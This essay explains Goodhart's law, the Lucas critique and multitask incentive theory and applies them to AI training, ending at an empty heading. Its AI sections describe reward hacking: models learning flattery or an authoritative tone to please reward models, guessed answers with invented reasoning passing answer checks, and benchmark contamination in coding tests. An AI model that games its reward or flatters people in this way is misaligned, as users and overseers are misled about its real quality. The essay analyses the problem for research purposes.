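# Goodhart's law and proxy objectives: the economics of distorted incentives applied to AI reward functions

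## Targets, measures and proxy objectives

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people act to raise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was discussing the money supply in 1975. The term now applies more widely, to cases where people cannot measure what they want and reward something measurable instead, such as examination marks in place of learning. Economists have developed a good deal of theory about this problem in their work on incentives. AI researchers face it too, because they commonly train systems to maximise a score, and the score rarely captures everything the designers want.

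### A repair shop

Until 1992, the American retailer Sears paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001), a survey of the economic theory of incentives, reports that mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs their cars did not need, California officials prepared to close the business across the state, and Sears abolished the commission plan.

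In this case, Sears is the *principal*, the party who wants something done, and the mechanic is the *agent*, the party who does it and chooses how. Sears's *target*, V, was presumably properly mended cars and customers who came back. It paid for the *measure*, P, which was the profit on authorised repairs. (Gibbons writes V as y and P as p.) The simplest pay formula is w = s + bP, where w is the wage, s is a fixed salary and b is the bonus rate, or *incentive strength*, which is how much the agent gains per unit of the measure. *Gaming* is action that raises P without raising V, such as replacing sound brakes.

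Suppose a needed repair brings the shop $100 of profit now and is worth $100 to it in the long run, while an unneeded one also brings $100 now but leaves the shop $50 worse off once customers find out. The mechanic values the effort of doing the needed repair at $8 and the effort of talking a customer into the unneeded one at $6. At a bonus rate of 10 per cent, he earns $10 on either job, so he does both. The shop gets $50 of V, the mechanic spends $14 of effort, and the net gain is $36. At 7 per cent, he does only the unneeded repair, because the $7 bonus doesn't cover the effort of the needed one. At 5 per cent, he does neither.

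No bonus on P will get the mechanic to do only the needed repair. If Sears could see V and pay him 10 per cent of it, he would lose $5 on the unneeded repair instead of earning $10, so he would do only the needed one, and the arrangement would create $92. Economists call this the *first best*, the outcome the parties would get if the principal could reward the target itself at no extra cost. The *distortion* is the gap between what the measure leads the agent to do and what the target calls for. Here it is one unneeded repair, at a cost of $56.

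A lot depends on what gaming costs the agent. If the mechanic has enough of a conscience that the swindle costs him the equivalent of $9, a rate of 8.5 per cent leads him to do only the needed repair.

Gibbons assumes that no court could enforce a contract that based pay on V. A judge can add up the profit on authorised repairs, but would struggle to establish whether each car needed the work, let alone how it affected the shop's reputation.

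### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The management scholar Steven Kerr published a short article on distorted incentives in 1975 and updated it in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995). Kerr argues that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do those things, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Yet many organisations reward behaviour they want to discourage and fail to reward the behaviour they hope to see.

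One of Kerr's cases is an insurance company that wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately and judged accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayment but mostly kept quiet about overpayment, so new clerks soon learned the office rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" The clerks' response also depended on how much they stood to gain or lose. The annual rise was 5 per cent for a few outstanding workers and 4 per cent for nearly everyone else, and with so little at stake many clerks ignored even the office rule. But they did respond to a rule that three absences in six months forfeited the entire rise. The company counted each absence once, however long it lasted, so a worker close to the limit had reason to extend a second absence to avoid a third.

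Kerr lists four causes, and Gibbons keeps the two that concern measurement. The first is a fascination with "objective" criteria. Managers look for simple, quantifiable standards, which may work well where the work is highly predictable but elsewhere lead people to pursue the standard itself. The second is too much emphasis on visible behaviour. A university can count a professor's publications more easily than it can judge their teaching, and a scout notices the player who scores before the one who passed the ball. Kerr's other two causes are hypocrisy, where the rewarder wanted the rewarded behaviour all along, and a preference for fairness or morality over efficiency.

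Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, objected to the word "folly". They argued that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a seemingly inconsistent reward may be a sensible way to do so. Their objection has some force, because a mismatch between what an organisation rewards and what it says it wants is evidence of distortion only if the stated aim is the real V.

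Kerr's evidence is also a collection of cases, some of which prove less than they seem to. In Broward County, Florida, court-appointed psychiatrists earned $325 for judging a person incapacitated and $125 for judging them competent. Of the 598 incapacity proceedings begun and completed there in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. Without the rate from a similar county that paid a flat fee, nobody can tell how much of this the fee explains. Gibbons broadly agrees with Kerr but gives a counterexample. When a company that installs car windscreens moved from salaries to piece rates, output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the scheme attracted workers who stood to gain from it. Windscreen fitting is narrow work and easy to check, and Gibbons adds that not all jobs are like that.

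### Campbell's law and the wording of Goodhart's

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating public programmes. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor.

Campbell's example of police "clearance rates", the share of crimes solved, shows how pressure can corrupt both a measure and the process it monitors. A department could distort the rate by not recording a complaint until it had solved the crime. It could also undermine justice by helping a burglar get a lighter sentence in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed. Campbell also compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People trusted the census and suspected the vote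 counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had few. He argued that this was because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes, while until recently almost no political decision had depended on the census.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, note that Campbell's law arguably has precedence over Goodhart's. Goodhart's original sentence was also narrower than its later fame suggests. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, he observed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, dates the printed volume to 1976. Goodhart was referring to regularities between the quantity of money and national income, which had failed when central banks began to use them to guide policy.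 In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that a blog on central banking reproduces without giving its source, he describes the sentence as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The version that most people quote came some twenty years later, from writers on accountability. Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, gave the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) drew on Hoskin in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on audit in British universities, which has the now familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

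Goodhart's 1975 sentence is about a relation between two quantities, which can fail without anyone cheating. Strathern's 1997 sentence is instead about the worth of a single measure, and it applies to an examination or a research ranking as well as to a monetary aggregate. By "target" she means the number that people must hit, which is P with a reward attached, not V.

### How a reward function trains an AI system

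When an AI system is trained, a score plays much the same role as the wage in the repair shop. A *reward function* is the rule that calculates this score from what the system did. The system tries something, the reward function scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the system's internal settings to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After many rounds, the behaviour has moved a long way towards whatever scores well. *Optimisation pressure* is how far it has moved, and a *proxy objective* is a measure that someone sets such a process to maximise.

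A designer can write the rule for chess by hand because winning is easy to define, but nobody has such a rule for a helpful and honest answer from a chatbot. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University, that designers use proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe, and because properties such as truthfulness and safety are hard to define simply in an algorithm. The mechanic's contract leaves out V for much the same reason.

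The usual substitute for a handwritten rule is a *reward model*, a learned version of the rule fitted to human judgements. Designers build and use one in four steps:

1. They take a language model that already writes fluent text and have it produce two answers to the same question, for many questions.
2. People pick the better answer in each pair.
3. The designers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It reads a question and an answer and returns a single number, and fitting adjusts it until the answers that people preferred tend to score higher.
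4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training moves the language model towards higher scores.

The formula behind the third step, the Bradley–Terry model, converts the gap between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer the higher-scoring answer. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50 per cent, a gap of one about 73 per cent and a gap of two about 88 per cent.

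In the fourth step, no person needs to judge each new answer. The reward model has learned to reward whatever went along with approval in the original sample, which according to Wang and colleagues includes superficial features such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting. A language model that learns to supply the tone without the substance has done what the mechanic did with the brakes. AI researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means obtaining high reward without the intended result. Wang and colleagues also cite a stricter definition by Joar Skalse and co-authors, under which reward hacking occurs only when optimising the proxy lowers expected performance on the true objective.

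Designers commonly hold the process back with a *KL penalty*, a charge for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. Training then maximises

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread their probabilities over possible answers. It is zero when they behave identically. The number β sets the price of moving away.

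Suppose the starting model gives a plain answer nine times in ten and a flattering one the tenth time, and the reward model scores the plain answer 1 and the flattering answer 2. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, training pushes the model towards flattering every time. With a penalty weight, β, of 1, the best trade-off is to flatter in 23 per cent of answers; at 0.5 the share is 45 per cent, and at 0.25 it is 86 per cent. The penalty is useful because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores are least reliable on answers unlike those. But the penalty doesn't correct the scores, and if the flattering answer really were better, it would hold back a real improvement.

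Designers can also change where the scores come from. Another AI model can replace the human judges at lower cost, though the scores then carry that model's blind spots. In mathematics and programming, software can check the final answer or run tests on the code. Such checks look very close to V, but Wang and colleagues argue that they are still open to reward hacking, contrary to what many people assume. A check on the final answer ignores how the model reached it, so a guess with invented reasoning can score as well as a sound derivation.

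### Four accounts of the gap

Manheim and Garrabrant observe that readers have interpreted Goodhart's law so broadly that it may have become ambiguous, and that the name covers several distinct failures. Four explanations of why P and V diverge should be kept separate, and the repair shop can illustrate all of them.

- A regularity breaks: authorised repairs were a fair guide to needed repairs only while nobody's pay depended on them.
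- Effort is misdirected: a bonus for selling repairs draws the mechanic's limited hours away from careful diagnosis, which earns him nothing.
- Terms are missing: the pay plan had no clause about whether the car needed the work, and the mechanic was free to act as though that did not matter.
- Error is selected: an owner who promotes the best of many mechanics on a noisy figure will tend to promote one whose figure flatters him, even if all of them are honest.

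The accounts differ on whether anyone has to respond to the reward. Misdirected effort requires an agent who has limited time and prefers more pay to less, whereas selected error requires only a noisy figure and a large field of candidates. So it matters a good deal whether a trained model is an agent in the economists' sense or just the product of a search. The accounts also suggest different remedies, namely a weaker bonus, a better-chosen measure, a fuller contract or a less exhaustive search, and a remedy for one failure may do nothing for another. How large the distortion is, in organisations and in trained systems, is an empirical question, as is whether V merely rises more slowly than P as pressure grows or at some point begins to fall.

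## Goodhart and Lucas: a regularity fails when policy relies on it

The regularity Goodhart had in mind was a *demand-for-money equation*, which predicts how much money people and firms will hold from their incomes, the price level and interest rates. A central bank that trusts such an equation can work backwards from it. It decides how fast it wants spending to grow, calculates the growth of money that should go with that, and moves interest rates until money grows at the right pace. The target V is steady prices and incomes, and the measure P is the stock of money. (A "monetary target", like Strathern's "target", is a figure for P.)

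### Britain from 1971 to 1974

Economists at the Bank of England began publishing such equations around 1970. Lionel Price, one of these economists, concluded in 1972 that the equations explained past movements in money well enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". In 1974 the Bank published a check by Hacche on how they had performed since. *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* fitted equations to data from the end of 1963 to the third quarter of 1971, then compared their predictions with the actual figures for the next ten quarters. It covered M1, or narrow money, which is mainly cash and current accounts, and M3, or broad money, which also includes deposits that pay interest.

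The dividing line was Competition and Credit Control, a reform that took effect in September 1971. Until then, the big high-street banks had run a cartel that paid depositors a standard two percentage points below the Bank of England's lending rate, and official ceilings had limited each bank's lending. The reform ended the cartel, lifted the ceilings and put all banks under the same reserve requirement. It also gave money a new role in policy. The Bank's Governor, Gordon Richardson, explained in its *Reflections on the conduct of monetary policy* (1978) that the authorities now attached importance to the growth of money and meant to control it through interest rates.

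The banks responded by competing for large deposits at market rates. They began to issue certificates of deposit (tradable receipts for large sums left with a bank) in their own names. Companies and other private holders outside the banks had about £420 million of these certificates in late 1971 and £1,470 million by the end of 1972.

Companies also found that they could sometimes profit by borrowing from one bank and depositing with another, which bankers called "round tripping". The safest borrowers paid one percentage point above the banks' base rates, which moved slowly, while money market rates could jump. If a company borrowed £1 million at 8 per cent and deposited it at 9 per cent, it made £10,000 a year, and M3 rose by £1 million although nobody had spent anything.

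M3 grew faster than its equation predicted in nine of the ten quarters. In eight of them the error was statistically significant, at more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for companies' holdings of M3 did worst, missing by more than 11 per cent in the third quarter of 1973, over five times its standard error. The test was lenient, because each prediction started from the previous quarter's true money stock, so errors could not build up. The M1 equation missed significantly in only two quarters. Over the whole period M1 rose by about 20 per cent and M3 by about 75 per cent.

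Hacche argued that the reform had made interest-bearing deposits more attractive, which would affect M3 but hardly change M1. He added the interest rate on certificates of deposit to the M3 equation and refitted it on data to the end of 1972. Its forecasts were then significantly wrong in only one of the next five quarters. This is weaker support than it looks, since he had tried four versions of the new variable and chose one partly because it forecast well. He warned that five quarters under the new system were too few to establish a lasting relation.

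### Whether targeting broke the equations

Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, a reprint of his Sydney paper, calls the experience of running the new system "troublesome and at times unhappy". In *Goodhart's law*, he calls his famous sentence a throwaway line and accepts that the shocks of 1973–74, when oil prices and inflation jumped and a property boom collapsed, would have weakened the old relations anyway. But he found it remarkable that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen as targets.

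The timing in Britain is evidence against the shocks as the main cause. The M3 equation was already making significant errors at the end of 1971 and throughout 1972, well before the oil shock of October 1973, and the M1 equation stayed fairly accurate through the same shocks. The shocks are a more plausible explanation for the errors in predicting households' M3 holdings, which the old equation tracked until early 1973 and then underpredicted by a growing margin.

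Two other economists, Artis and Lewis, suggested that people had more money than they wanted to hold. Hacche replied that a surplus of money should have shown up in M1 too, and that companies with unwanted cash would hardly have borrowed so heavily.

But the British case isn't clean evidence for Goodhart's law either. The reform gave money a bigger role in policy and freed the banks to compete at the same time, and the competition could have made the equation fail even if policymakers had ignored M3. Nobody earned a bonus for raising M3, and the government published no monetary target until 1976.

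Goodhart's account of how countries chose their targets also fits Britain badly. He writes that each country, Britain included, tended to pick the aggregate with the most stable past relation to incomes. But in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987*, a memoir and history, Hotson (2010), a former junior economist at the Bank, writes that Bank economists found reasonably stable relations for M1 in the 1970s but reported internally in 1977 that they could find no simple equation for M3. According to Hotson, the government targeted M3 anyway because its growth could be linked to government borrowing, so the target could put pressure on public spending.

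*On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, reports a 1985 study by Andersen of a range of developed economies. In each country, demand for the targeted aggregate behaved differently from demand for the others. This bears more directly on whether targeting caused the change, because a national shock alone would not obviously affect the targeted aggregate differently. But central banks did not choose their targets at random. If they chose the aggregate with the best past fit, some of that fit was probably luck and would have faded even if nobody had responded to the targeting. Targeting probably caused some of the breakdown, but this evidence can't show how much.

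The same paper adds that changing habits takes effort, so a small change in policy may leave a relation intact. Kerr's insurance clerks similarly ignored a rule when only one percentage point of pay was at stake. But a series of small policy changes can together give people a reason to respond.

### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas supplied the theory that Goodhart's remark lacked. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), he observed that governments compared policies by changing the policy in a statistical model of the economy while holding the fitted coefficients fixed. But the coefficients summarise people's choices, which depend on what they expect policy to be. An estimated relation therefore contains people's responses to the old policy, and a new policy will change that relation.

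Lucas's main example was the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for output and employment to be high when inflation is high. Suppose a seller sees the price of her goods rise unexpectedly. She can't tell whether demand for her own goods has risen, which would make extra production worthwhile, or whether all prices are rising, which would not. She guesses that it is a bit of both and produces slightly more. A simplified version of Lucas's model has two equations:

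output gap = k × (inflation − expected inflation)

inflation = π + surprise

The output gap is the percentage by which output exceeds its normal level, and π is the average inflation that policy produces. People understand the policy, so they expect π. The strength of the sellers' response is k = h × R/(R + G). Here R is the variance of individual prices around the general level, G is the variance of surprises in the general level, and h is how strongly a seller responds when she knows that only her own price has risen.

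Let h be 0.5, R be 4 and G be 1, so that k is 0.4, and let average inflation be 2 per cent. A statistician who sees only output and inflation will fit the line

output gap = 0.4 × inflation − 0.8

The line is accurate. In a year of 4 per cent inflation, output is on average 0.8 per cent above normal. A government that treats the line as a menu will expect 7 per cent inflation to hold output 2 per cent above normal for good. But once people expect 7 per cent, the average output gap returns to zero. If the new policy also makes inflation more erratic, so that G rises to 4, sellers learn to read less into a price rise and k falls to 0.25. The statistician would now fit

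output gap = 0.25 × inflation − 1.75

Both numbers have changed, although h and R, which describe the sellers and their markets, have not.

Lucas praised the models' short-term forecasting record. He attributed it to forecasters refitting their equations often and adjusting the constant when recent errors ran in one direction. These corrections keep the next quarter's forecast close, but they don't show what an untried policy would do. To predict that, an economist has to model what stays fixed, such as h and R, and work out people's responses afresh. Lucas thought this was feasible for a stable policy rule that people understood, and perhaps impossible for one-off measures.

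Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique but is somewhat broader. Authorities that announce a target want to be seen to hit it, so they may also change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by those they regulate.

### Applicants who know the scoring formula

Goodhart later applied the same reasoning to machine learning. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) model a statistician who fits a prediction formula to past records that nobody had manipulated, then publishes the formula. The people it scores next can alter the information they supply, at a cost.

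Suppose a lender's formula gives an applicant b points for each unit of some input, such as savings, so that b is the strength of the incentive. An applicant can make the input look larger by a units, perhaps by borrowing from a relative for a week, at a cost of ca²/2, where c sets how quickly the cost rises. One more unit adds b points and costs ca, so the applicant stops when the two are equal, at a = b/c. If b is 2 and c is 4, each applicant inflates the input by half a unit, at a cost equivalent to half a point, and every score is one point too high. Hennessy and Goodhart call this excess, b²/c, *Goodhart bias*, and it quadruples when b doubles.

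The lender can correct the bias by subtracting one point from every score. The predictions are then as good as they were on the clean records, but manipulation still costs each applicant the equivalent of half a point, because anyone who stopped would lose a point. The right correction depends on how manipulation is costed. If the cost depends on the percentage by which applicants inflate their savings, those with more savings inflate them by more, and the lender has to lower b instead, from 2 to about 1.46 with the same numbers. In Hennessy and Goodhart's general method, which follows Lucas, the statistician works out how past applicants would have responded to each candidate formula, alters their records accordingly, and then judges the fit.

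They also find an unexpected benefit in *ridge regression*, a standard method that keeps a formula's coefficients small so that the formula doesn't fit noise. When several inputs are equally costly to manipulate, the bias is the sum of the squared coefficients divided by c, and ridge regression limits that sum. But a statistician who cares only about accuracy will still leave the coefficients too large, because the applicants bear the cost of manipulation.

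These corrections require the statistician to know c, and they assume that c is the same for everyone. Hennessy and Goodhart note that in related work by Frankel and Kartik, differences between agents make it impossible to remove the bias completely. A reward model has a similar weakness to the lender's formula, since designers fit it to answers written before any system was trained to score well on it. But nobody has a figure comparable to c for how hard it is to shift a language model's answers, and a training algorithm shifts them rather than an applicant weighing costs.

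### Exposure and faulty tests in a coding benchmark

AI developers also rely on measures to judge finished systems. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. A model receives a description of a fault and the unrepaired code, then writes a fix that must pass tests it cannot see. The share of problems solved, P, became a standard figure in announcements of new models, as a proxy for skill at real software work, V.

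In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, but only one fits Goodhart and Lucas's account.

That reason is exposure in training. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models about the problems, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Google's model did so from a task's identification number alone. The regularity failed because a high score is weaker evidence of skill once models have read the repairs than it was when they had to work them out.

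This can happen without anyone gaming the benchmark. Its problems came from popular public code, which developers use for training whether or not they care about the benchmark. The case therefore resembles the British one, where banks were chasing deposits, not trying to raise M3. OpenAI did not estimate how much of the rise in scores came from exposure to the problems.

Faulty tests, by contrast, made P a poor measure from the start, whether or not anyone relied on it. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details that a correct fix need not have. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features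 that the description never mentioned. These faults were present when the benchmark was released, before any developer had trained a model with it in mind.

The audit covered only problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to all 500. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier error-rate estimate of 5 to 10 per cent and now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch AI also deletes each project's later history before a test, so that a model can't game the benchmark by looking up the human repair.

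The two problems also interact, because prior exposure to a project can help a model pass a faulty test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

### Which way the relation fails

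Faulty tests lower a model's score on SWE-bench Verified and exposure to the benchmark raises it, so knowing that the benchmark has become unreliable isn't enough to tell whether a given score is too high or too low. Similarly, Goodhart predicts that a regularity will collapse and Lucas explains why its coefficients will move, but neither principle specifies the direction.

In the Phillips curve example, the government gets less output than the old relation suggested. In Lucas's example of a tax credit for new machinery, the policy has a larger effect than forecast. The standard forecasts treated any change in the credit as permanent. Lucas calculated that if the credit was usually off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would raise the stock of machinery that firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as those forecasts implied, since firms would hurry to buy while it lasted.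 For a credit that was frequent but always brief, the increase would be about seven times as large as forecast. (Both figures assume that firms adjust fully within a year.) In his example of consumer spending, where the government adds a steadily growing supplement to people's incomes, the forecast can be too high or too low, depending on how fast the supplement grows and how people form their expectations.

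Hennessy and Goodhart can predict that scores will be too high only because they assume that every applicant wants a higher score and must spend a known amount of effort or money to get one. If the formula set a tax bill instead, people would try to lower it. Predicting the direction of the failure requires a model of what the agent gains from the measure, how much effort or money each way of changing it takes, and what else the agent could have done with the same effort.

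## Holmström and Milgrom: rewarding one task draws effort from others

Paying teachers for their pupils' test scores gives them a reason to spend more time on what the tests cover. Opponents argue that this time will come out of creative thinking, speaking and writing, and that a fixed salary would be better. The standard economic model of incentives could not represent this objection, because its agent had a single task and a bonus could only make him work harder. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks. A bonus then also directs his attention, and it can cause *effort substitution*, a shift of limited effort from unrewarded tasks to rewarded ones.

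Effort substitution doesn't require dishonesty. The mechanic who sold unneeded brakes was gaming his measure, whereas a teacher who replaces a class debate with a spelling drill is doing real work. Her pupils will spell better but get less practice at debating.

### Efforts, costs and a noisy measure

With two tasks and one measure, the model has these parts:

- t₁ and t₂ are the efforts that the agent gives to each task. For a teacher, t₁ could be basic skills and t₂ higher-order thinking.
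- V(t₁, t₂) is what those efforts are worth to the principal, which is the target.
- C(t₁, t₂) is what they cost the agent in tiredness and lost leisure, expressed in money.
- x₁ = t₁ + ε₁ is the measure. The noise ε₁ averages zero and has variance σ₁². A class's test score depends on the teaching, but also on who was ill that day.
- w = s + b₁x₁ is the wage, a salary plus a bonus, as in the repair shop.
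- r is the strength of the agent's dislike of risk.

(Holmstrom and Milgrom write B for V and α for b.)

A noisy measure makes pay uncertain. The agent values an uncertain wage at its average minus a charge for risk, ½rb₁²σ₁², so doubling the bonus rate b₁ quadruples the charge. If rσ₁² is 1, the charge is 0.125 at a bonus rate of 0.5 and 0.5 at a rate of 1. The principal bears this charge because she has to offer a salary, s, high enough for the agent to accept the job. The best contract therefore maximises V − C − ½rb₁²σ₁², and s only determines how the two share the total.

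Holmström and Milgrom had given a reason for the straight-line wage in 1987. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, illustrates it with a salesperson who earns a lump sum for reaching a monthly target. Once she has reached the target, or can see that she won't, she has a reason to delay the next sale until the following month. Under a constant commission, each sale is worth the same to her in either month, so she gains nothing by moving it. In the 1987 model, the agent can adjust his effort as he watches his results accumulate, and under certain assumptions about risk, the best contract is a straight line.

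### One measured task and one unmeasured task

If no test captures higher-order thinking, the teacher increases t₁ until one more unit costs her b₁, and t₂ until one more unit costs her nothing.

The bonus's effect on t₂ depends on how effort on one task changes her cost of effort on the other. In the formula below, V₁ and V₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which extra effort on each task becomes more costly as she does more of it. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the cost of extra effort on the other. The tasks are *substitutes* if C₁₂ is positive, perhaps because both draw on the same evening of preparation, and *complements* if it is negative, so that preparing one makes the other easier.

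When t₁ rises by one unit, the teacher changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂, which brings the cost of her last unit of t₂ back to zero. The school therefore gains V₁ on the measured task and loses V₂C₁₂/C₂₂ on the other. It should raise the bonus until this net gain equals the extra cost of effort and risk, which happens at

b₁ = (V₁ − V₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

In the table, V₁, V₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ₁² equal 1, and only C₁₂ varies. The middle columns show how much each effort changes when b₁ rises by one.

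| C₁₂ | Change in t₁ | Change in t₂ | Best b₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +1.33 | +0.67 | 0.86 |
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | +1.33 | −0.67 | 0.29 |
| 0.9 | +5.26 | −4.74 | 0.08 |

In the last row, the school should pay only a very small bonus. The teacher responds very strongly to it, but nearly all the extra effort on basic skills is diverted from teaching higher-order thinking, so the school gains little. In a one-task model, such a strong response would be a reason to raise the bonus.

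Better tests would not remove the problem. If the test measured basic skills perfectly, σ₁² would be zero, and with C₁₂ at 0.5 the best bonus would be 0.5, half of what the effort is worth. The best bonus can even be negative. If higher-order thinking is worth three times as much as basic skills, the best b₁ is −0.29, a fine for good scores. Teachers could avoid the fine by letting scores drop, so in practice the school would pay no bonus.

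Holmström concludes that a principal can encourage work that is hard to measure either by paying for it directly, using whatever poor measure exists, or by paying less for the work that competes with it.

In the formula, the tasks interact only through the agent's costs, so it makes no difference whether they are more valuable together. A school may think that spelling is of little use to pupils who can't construct an argument, but this won't stop a teacher from shifting her time to spelling.

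It also assumes that the teacher puts some effort into higher-order thinking without being paid for it. One-task models usually assume that nobody works without a bonus, and Holmstrom and Milgrom note that this is harmless with one task but matters a great deal with several. If the teacher put no effort into higher-order thinking to begin with, a bonus on test scores couldn't draw any away, and the best rate with substitute tasks would go back to 0.50. So the argument for a weak bonus is strongest where people care about their work.

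### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 takes substitution to its limit. A homeowner hires a contractor. She can check whether he finishes on time, but she can't measure his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice. Let t₁ now be the hours he gives to this unmeasured care, and t₂ the hours he gives to keeping the schedule. The proposition rests on four assumptions:

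- An hour costs him the same whichever task he spends it on, so C depends only on t₁ + t₂.
- He willingly works a certain number of hours, t̄, for a fixed wage, and his cost is lowest at that number.
- The job is worthless if he takes no care at all, however punctual he is.
- The homeowner can measure only the result of t₂.

The proposition is that the best contract pays a fixed wage and no bonus. The proof compares three cases.

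1. With no bonus, the contractor works t̄ hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes. She asks for the most valuable split, and he bears no risk.
2. With any positive bonus, an hour on the schedule earns him something and an hour of care earns nothing, though both cost the same. He gives every hour to the schedule, and V is zero. His costs are no lower than before, since t̄ was already the cheapest number of hours for him.
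3. With a negative bonus, he spends no time on the schedule. The most the homeowner can get is t̄ hours of care alone. She could have asked for that under the fixed wage, and a more even split was worth more to her.

Suppose he is willing to work 16 hours a week without a bonus, and V = (t₁t₂)^(1/3). Under a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for eight hours on each task, and V is the cube root of 64, or 4. Under a bonus on t₂ alone, he may well work more than 16 hours, but he spends all of them on the schedule, so V is 0 whether the bonus is a cent or a thousand dollars.

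The proof does not depend on r, so the result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to risk. Economists usually advise charging such an agent a fixed fee and letting him keep the full value of what he produces. The homeowner can't do this, because nobody can measure V well enough to write it into a contract.

As evidence, Holmström and Milgrom point out that home-remodelling contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive, whereas commercial construction contracts often do. They attribute the difference to commercial buyers' ability to specify and check quality. This is an observation about common practice, not a statistical test, and they acknowledge that the difference could also arise because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void a deadline clause.

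### What the collapse to zero depends on

The drop from 4 to 0 depends mainly on the assumption that the contractor's hours are perfectly interchangeable. Suppose instead that he likes variety and finds it increasingly tiresome to depart from eight hours of each task. If his departures on the two tasks are u and v, and they cost him ½u² + ½v² + ½uv, C₁₂ is still 0.5, as in the table. For a contractor who is indifferent to risk, the best bonus is then about 0.08 an hour, which raises V to 4.01. A bonus of 1 an hour, about twelve times as large, moves only 40 minutes away from care. This larger bonus is wasteful but not disastrous, because V rises to 4.09 while the rearranged week costs the contractor 0.67.

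The collapse also depends on care being essential. If V were √t₁ + √t₂, punctual but careless work would still have some value. From the same 16 hours, the fixed wage would produce 5.66 and a bonus on the schedule would produce 4. The bonus could even be the better choice if it persuaded him to work more than 32 hours and the extra effort wasn't too great a burden on him.

If the contractor gave no hours freely, a fixed wage would produce nothing either, and the homeowner would have no reason to prefer it. But she doesn't need him to follow her wishes exactly. V would still be 3.6 if he gave 12 of his 16 hours to whichever task he preferred.

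The answer would also change if care could be measured, even poorly. Holmström explains that when the two tasks are perfect substitutes, the principal must pay the same rate for both, so that the agent has no reason to favour either. The noisier measure keeps both rates low, because a high rate on it would expose the agent to a lot of risk. As the noise grows without limit, the common rate falls to zero and the principal is back to paying a fixed wage.

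If the principal could measure both tasks, they could also pay for joint success. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, study tasks that compete for the agent's effort but are worth more to the principal together. They find that the best contract reserves large rewards for success on several tasks at once, so that the agent treats the tasks as complements. A homeowner who could judge care once the work was finished might pay a bonus only if the work was both punctual and careful.

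When tasks are complements, a bonus for one can raise effort on both, as in the first row of the table. Wang and Huang (2026) apply the 1991 model to AI reward models in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They accept a milder version of this point, that if the same reasoning effort improves both accuracy and coherence, a reward for one will also benefit the other. But they argue that the neglect persists wherever the overlap is incomplete. That claim is too broad, because effort on the unmeasured task rises with the bonus if the tasks are strong enough complements. Their model excludes this case by giving the agent a fixed budget of effort, so more effort on one task always leaves less for the rest.

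Effort can also collapse suddenly in models other than the home contractor example. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, analyse a different family of models, which allows for both substitutes and complements. They find that the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that a small change in the underlying conditions can make the agent's effort collapse.

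### Fixed wages inside firms

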